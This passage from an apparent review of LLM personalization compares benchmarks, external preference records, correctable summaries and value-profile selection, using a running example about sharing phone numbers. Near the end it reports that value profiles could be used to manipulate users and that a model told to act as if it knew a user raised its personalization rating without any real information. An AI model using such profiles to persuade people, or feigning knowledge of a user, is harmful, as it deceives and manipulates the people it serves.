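Ruth and Daniel have the same record as the user in the restaurant example. Neither let an online shop save their card details, and both chose the map app that keeps no journey history. Ruth made both choices because she cares about privacy. Daniel was shopping on a borrowed laptop, and he chose the map app because a friend uses it. When the restaurant asks for their phone numbers, an assistant that follows the record closely will withhold both. Ruth would approve, but Daniel will miss the text saying his table is ready.

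Under the earlier assumptions, a model with b = 1 withholds the number. A model with b = 0.5 shares it, which suits Daniel but not Ruth. No weight suits both people, because nothing in the record distinguishes Daniel from Ruth.

The weight on examples that works best on average depends on how often people choose for incidental reasons. Suppose half of all recorded choices are incidental, with either option equally likely regardless of the person's values. Privacy-first users then take the private option 62.5% of the time and convenience-first users 37.5%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.67. Two private choices raise the probability that the user is privacy-first to only 41%, and the better prediction is that the user will share the number. A model that assumes every choice reflects the user's values reaches the same answer if its weight on examples, b, is about 0.47. Following examples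 more closely therefore improves personalization only if the model also judges how much each choice reveals.

### What benchmarks report about size

Three benchmarks give different impressions of whether larger models personalize better.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025) gave models a written profile of a user, a question and two answers, and asked which answer suited that user better. Human annotators had already chosen the better answer in each of the 8,298 cases.

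*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used real Amazon reviews. The models received some past reviews from each of two to four people who had bought the same item, then ranked those people by how much they liked it. To correct for generous and harsh reviewers, Tan and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from their rating of the item. The score, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so random ranking scores about 0.

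*LUNAR* contains about 950 simulated app records per user over 12 weeks, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. The model answers a request using those records, and GPT-5.1 grades the answer's personalization from 1 to 5.

| Study | Model family | Score by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 7 billion: 71.4%; 14 billion: 76.0%; 32 billion: 77.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 7 billion: 0.05; 14 billion: 0.10; 32 billion: 0.13; 72 billion: 0.11 |
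| Tan and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 9 billion: 0.09; 27 billion: 0.08 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion: 0.04; 70 billion: 0.14; 405 billion: 0.14 |
| *LUNAR* | Qwen3 | 0.6 billion: 1.81; 8 billion: 2.56; 14 billion: 2.60; 32 billion: 2.42 |

The first two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and both found improvement with each increase in size. Tan and colleagues report a decline at 72 billion, a size Tao and colleagues did not test.

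The tasks also require different abilities. In PersonaFeedback, the profile states what the user is like, so the model only has to recognise a suitable answer and doesn't have to infer anything about the user. When Tao and colleagues replaced the profile with retrieved material that the user had shown interest in, models did no better than they did with no information about the user. The steady gains with model size are therefore gains in applying a known profile.

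To rank shoppers, a model has to work out what distinguishes one person from another, after the scoring has removed most of what general knowledge could predict. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 0.18, which means it put about 59% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. With scores this low, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two model sizes means little.

In *LUNAR*, the model must also find the few relevant records among hundreds. When the prompt contained only the relevant records, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters rose from 2.42 to 3.12, which tied it with the 8-billion version but left it behind the 14-billion version, at 3.27. Irrelevant records thus explain why it fell behind the 8-billion version, but not why it fell behind the 14-billion one. Newer training can also outweigh size. Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters scored 3.63 on the full records, slightly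 above Qwen3.5 with 397 billion.

### Evidence ignored and evidence misapplied

A low score does not show whether a model neglected the user's record or drew the wrong lesson from it. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines this directly. Its simulated users have preferences that depend on the situation. For example, one researcher wants to emphasise classical methods in a paper with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, but computational methods in a paper with Dr. Park. The model reads eight earlier conversations and a new request, then states what the user will want this time.

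Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst answers from each of two models:

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Used a preference from an irrelevant situation | 86% | 40% |
| Relied on the request itself or common sense | 10% | 50% |
| Too vague | 2% | 6% |
| Made up a preference | 2% | 4% |

Half of Llama's errors came from ignoring the evidence. A model that does this would treat Ruth like anybody else. DeepSeek-R1's errors came mostly from misapplying the evidence, as when a model treats Daniel's borrowed laptop as evidence of his views on privacy. Telling a model to pay more attention to the user's history might fix the first kind of error but add to the second.

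The percentages describe only bad answers, and DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer of them. Its overall F1 score was 49.3, compared with 36.2 for Llama. F1 combines how much of the true preference an answer covers with how much of the answer is correct. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 37.9, higher than Llama, which is more than five times its size.

Both models improved greatly when given only the relevant conversations, DeepSeek-R1 to 70.8 and Llama to 66.5. When Kim and colleagues stated the preference outright, nearly every model could write a response that satisfied it. Most of the difficulty is therefore in working out which part of the record applies, a step that Tao and colleagues' benchmark leaves out.

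### Preferences that stereotypes cannot predict

A model can also seem to personalize well because it knows what certain kinds of people tend to like. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, removed that advantage by linking users to preferences at random. Each simulated user has a way of writing, such as enthusiastic or dry. A hidden table C then determines which style of answer the user prefers:

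preferred styles = C × user's attributes

Enthusiastic users like persuasive answers in one version of the table, but in another they dislike them or care about a different style. The reward for an answer multiplies the strength of each preference, positive or negative, by a judge's rating of how strongly the answer shows that style. An unpersonalized answer rated 7 for persuasiveness, for example, earns +7 when the user likes persuasion and −7 when the user dislikes it. Because the signs are random, these rewards cancel on average, so a model that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero even if the judge is biased towards some styles.

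The design resembles the experiments with "foo" and "bar" labels, where word meanings could not help. The demonstrations in those prompts contained the whole mapping, whereas a user's history here contains only their own requests. These show how the user writes but not which answers they like, so the model has to learn the link between the two from the feedback of 4,000 other simulated users.

Spohn and colleagues compared several ways of using that feedback. Retrieval finds the three most similar users and adds either their preferred and rejected answers or a summary of their preferences to the prompt. Routing trains a small separate classifier to predict the user's preferred style from the history, then tells the language model to write in that style. The table gives the number of users for whom the personalized answer beat an unpersonalized one, divided by the number for whom it lost.

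| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieved summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| True preference supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A ratio of 1.79 means winning about 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, while 1.17 means winning 54%. So personalizing from evidence can work without a helpful prior, but here the classifier learned most of the mapping and the language model only carried out its instruction. More evidence also helped, with the routing ratio rising from 1.79 to 2.21 when four earlier requests were used instead of two.

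Spohn and colleagues attribute the weak retrieval results to the language model's limited ability to interpret the examples, because adding more training users barely helped. Poor retrieval could also explain this, since the system that looks for similar users tends to match topics rather than writing styles, however many users it can search. The two language models also come from different families and generations, so Qwen's better results do not isolate the effect of size.

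### A preference record outside the model

If a language model uses a record unreliably, a developer can let a simpler program act on it. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, tested this on an agent that chooses a tool for each request, such as which of six services to use when the user asks for a cappuccino. Each request goes through these steps:

1. The language model identifies the subject area, which narrows the choice to six tools.
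2. A program on the user's device gives each tool a score, made up of its estimated chance of pleasing the user and a bonus for tools it has rarely tried. It selects the tool with the highest score.
3. The language model checks whether the user named a tool. If so, that tool replaces the program's selection.
4. The program updates its record according to whether the user was satisfied.

Regret is the number of requests, out of 500, on which the agent chose a tool other than the one the simulated user wanted. The table shows results with GPT-5.2. "Varying preferences" means a user favours some tools but does not always want the same one, so no method could avoid every mistake.

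| Method | Regret, varying preferences | Regret, one fixed favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a record | 375.5 | 376.0 |
| Language model with the record in its prompt | 327.1 | 266.0 |
| Record alone | 279.2 | 137.1 |
| Record decides unless the user names a tool | 256.8 | 122.4 |

Putting the record in the prompt worked worse than leaving the language model out of the choice. Tests with a smaller model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, suggest why. When the prompt listed the user's preferences as percentages, the model departed from the one with the highest percentage on 86.7% of ordinary requests. A strict rule to follow that preference reduced this only to 68.8%, although following the record was about three times as accurate as departing from it.

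The external record can increase regret when many requests already indicate the right tool. Gan and colleagues rewrote some requests to describe the right tool without naming it. With a third of requests written this way, the external record still gave the lowest regret. With two thirds, Qwen3's regret was 235.3 with the external record and 149.4 without any record, because the program kept applying habits to requests that already described the right tool.

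Incidental choices weaken the record too. With Qwen3, reversing a random fifth of the feedback, a rough stand-in for choices like Daniel's, raised regret from 262.1 to 322.0, which was still better than putting the record in the prompt. Such errors tend to average out over hundreds of requests, but not over two. A record of tools also cannot help with a new kind of decision. For example, an assistant cannot infer from Ruth's preferred coffee service whether to give a restaurant her phone number.

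### Summaries that users can correct

Daniel could solve his problem immediately if he saw what the assistant had concluded about him. *From Weights to Words* describes a system that makes this possible. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into ten named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, these include privacy and tradition. A small statistical model then uses 20 of a person's choices to estimate how much each dimension matters to them. After each choice, the person can see three of the system's inferences and correct them.

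Even before anyone made corrections, naming the dimensions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on moral dilemmas and 6.8 on films, compared with a model restricted to ten random directions in the same data. The named dimensions change the prior over rules, so the system never considers some unlikely explanations, such as a student choosing Brown over Penn State because Brown comes first in the alphabet.

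Corrections had a smaller and less consistent effect, measured against the system without them:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adjust each inference on a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The change of −0.7 was not statistically significant. Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices, which is promising for new users. But participants preferred the corrected summaries in all four cases, including the one where accuracy did not improve. A user's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it will predict their choices.

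### Selecting the values that matter for a query

A complete profile can distract a model in the same way as a long record. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from a questionnaire instead of past choices. A person rates how similar they are to the people in 57 short descriptions, and the answers give a score for each of 19 values, relative to that person's own average. For each query, a language model then rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two numbers and selects the two values with the highest results:

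priority = user's score for the value × relevance to the query

Suppose somebody asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up:

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for others | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Independence | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The prompt instructs the model to base its advice on security and independence and to play down achievement. It leaves out caring for others, the user's most important value.

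Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method on 1,501 written dilemmas using profiles of 152 real people. Responses matched a person's priorities better when personalized with the selected values than with the full profile, demographic details or no personalization. Adding further training for each value worked best. Self-enhancement values, such as power, were the hardest to bring out. The tests measured the values expressed in a response, not whether the person would follow the advice or benefit from it.

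Models did better in both Kim and colleagues' tests and those in *LUNAR* when they received only the relevant part of a record, which also supports selection. But the researchers in those tests already knew which part was relevant, while an assistant has to decide for itself. If it fails to notice that a booking form raises a question of privacy, it will treat Ruth like an average customer.

### Asking when the examples are ambiguous

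When a person's choices all fit two rules equally well, as with the family doctors and on the Deep Value Benchmark, more choices of the same kind cannot show the model which rule the person follows, but asking the person one question could.

Questions also take up the user's time, so an assistant should ask only when:

probability of a wrong guess × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

When the assistant puts 69% on privacy, it has a 31% chance of being wrong about the phone number. If a mistake is as annoying as ten questions, the expected annoyance of going ahead equals that of 3.1 questions, so the assistant should ask its one question. At 98%, the expected annoyance falls to 0.2 questions, and it should go ahead. This rule depends on the model's confidence being realistic. Instruction tuning made two of the models that Sorensen and colleagues tested overconfident, and a model like that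 would ask too rarely.

None of the five benchmarks in this section lets a model ask the user questions, so they cannot measure how much asking would help. *From Weights to Words* comes closest with its measurement of corrections, but its system shows its inferences after every choice, and the paper leaves choosing the most informative question to future work.

### For and against personalizing to values

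The main argument for using values is that they carry over to new situations. Unlike a list of past purchases, a person's values can inform a decision about a phone number, a job or a family argument. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that many requests for advice have no single correct answer, so a model that gives everybody the same answer imposes somebody's priorities. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, they found a conflict between values in 25% of those that sought personal advice. Using individual profiles also avoids the assumption that everyone of the same age or political affiliation wants the same thing.

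One objection is that people's values don't fully determine what they want. In the benchmark from Kim and colleagues, the researcher has opposite preferences when working with Dr. Chen and with Dr. Park. A wish to keep both collaborations going might explain both preferences, but an assistant that knew about this wish would still need the details of each relationship to decide which methods to emphasise in which paper.

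Critics also warn that personalization can reinforce the views people already hold. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method could do this, because its prompt plays down relevant values that the user ranks low and its evaluation rewards answers whose priorities resemble the user's. Somebody who cares little about achievement would hear less about how a job could help their career, even if they had never considered that benefit. This matters more for advice than for delegated tasks, such as filling in a form for Ruth, where the assistant is supposed to follow her values. If she asks what to do with her life, she may benefit most from a consideration she usually neglects.

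A profile that shows which reasons matter to someone also shows how to persuade them, so it could be used to manipulate them. For example, a company could present the same product as safe to one customer and adventurous to another. Users may not notice, because a model can seem to know a person without any information about them. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no facts about them, and a language-model judge's rating of its personalization rose from 0.81 to 1.78. Letting people inspect their profile would help them object to what it contains, but would not show them how an assistant used it in a particular answer.

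Personalization can have side effects even when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. In tests by Spohn and colleagues, routing lowered Qwen's accuracy on questions about age bias by 14.1 percentage points. In *LUNAR*, models that personalized more tended to protect privacy less, for example by repeating exact times and places or drawing conclusions about a user's personality. Six of the 19 models still scored above the midpoint on both personalization and privacy.
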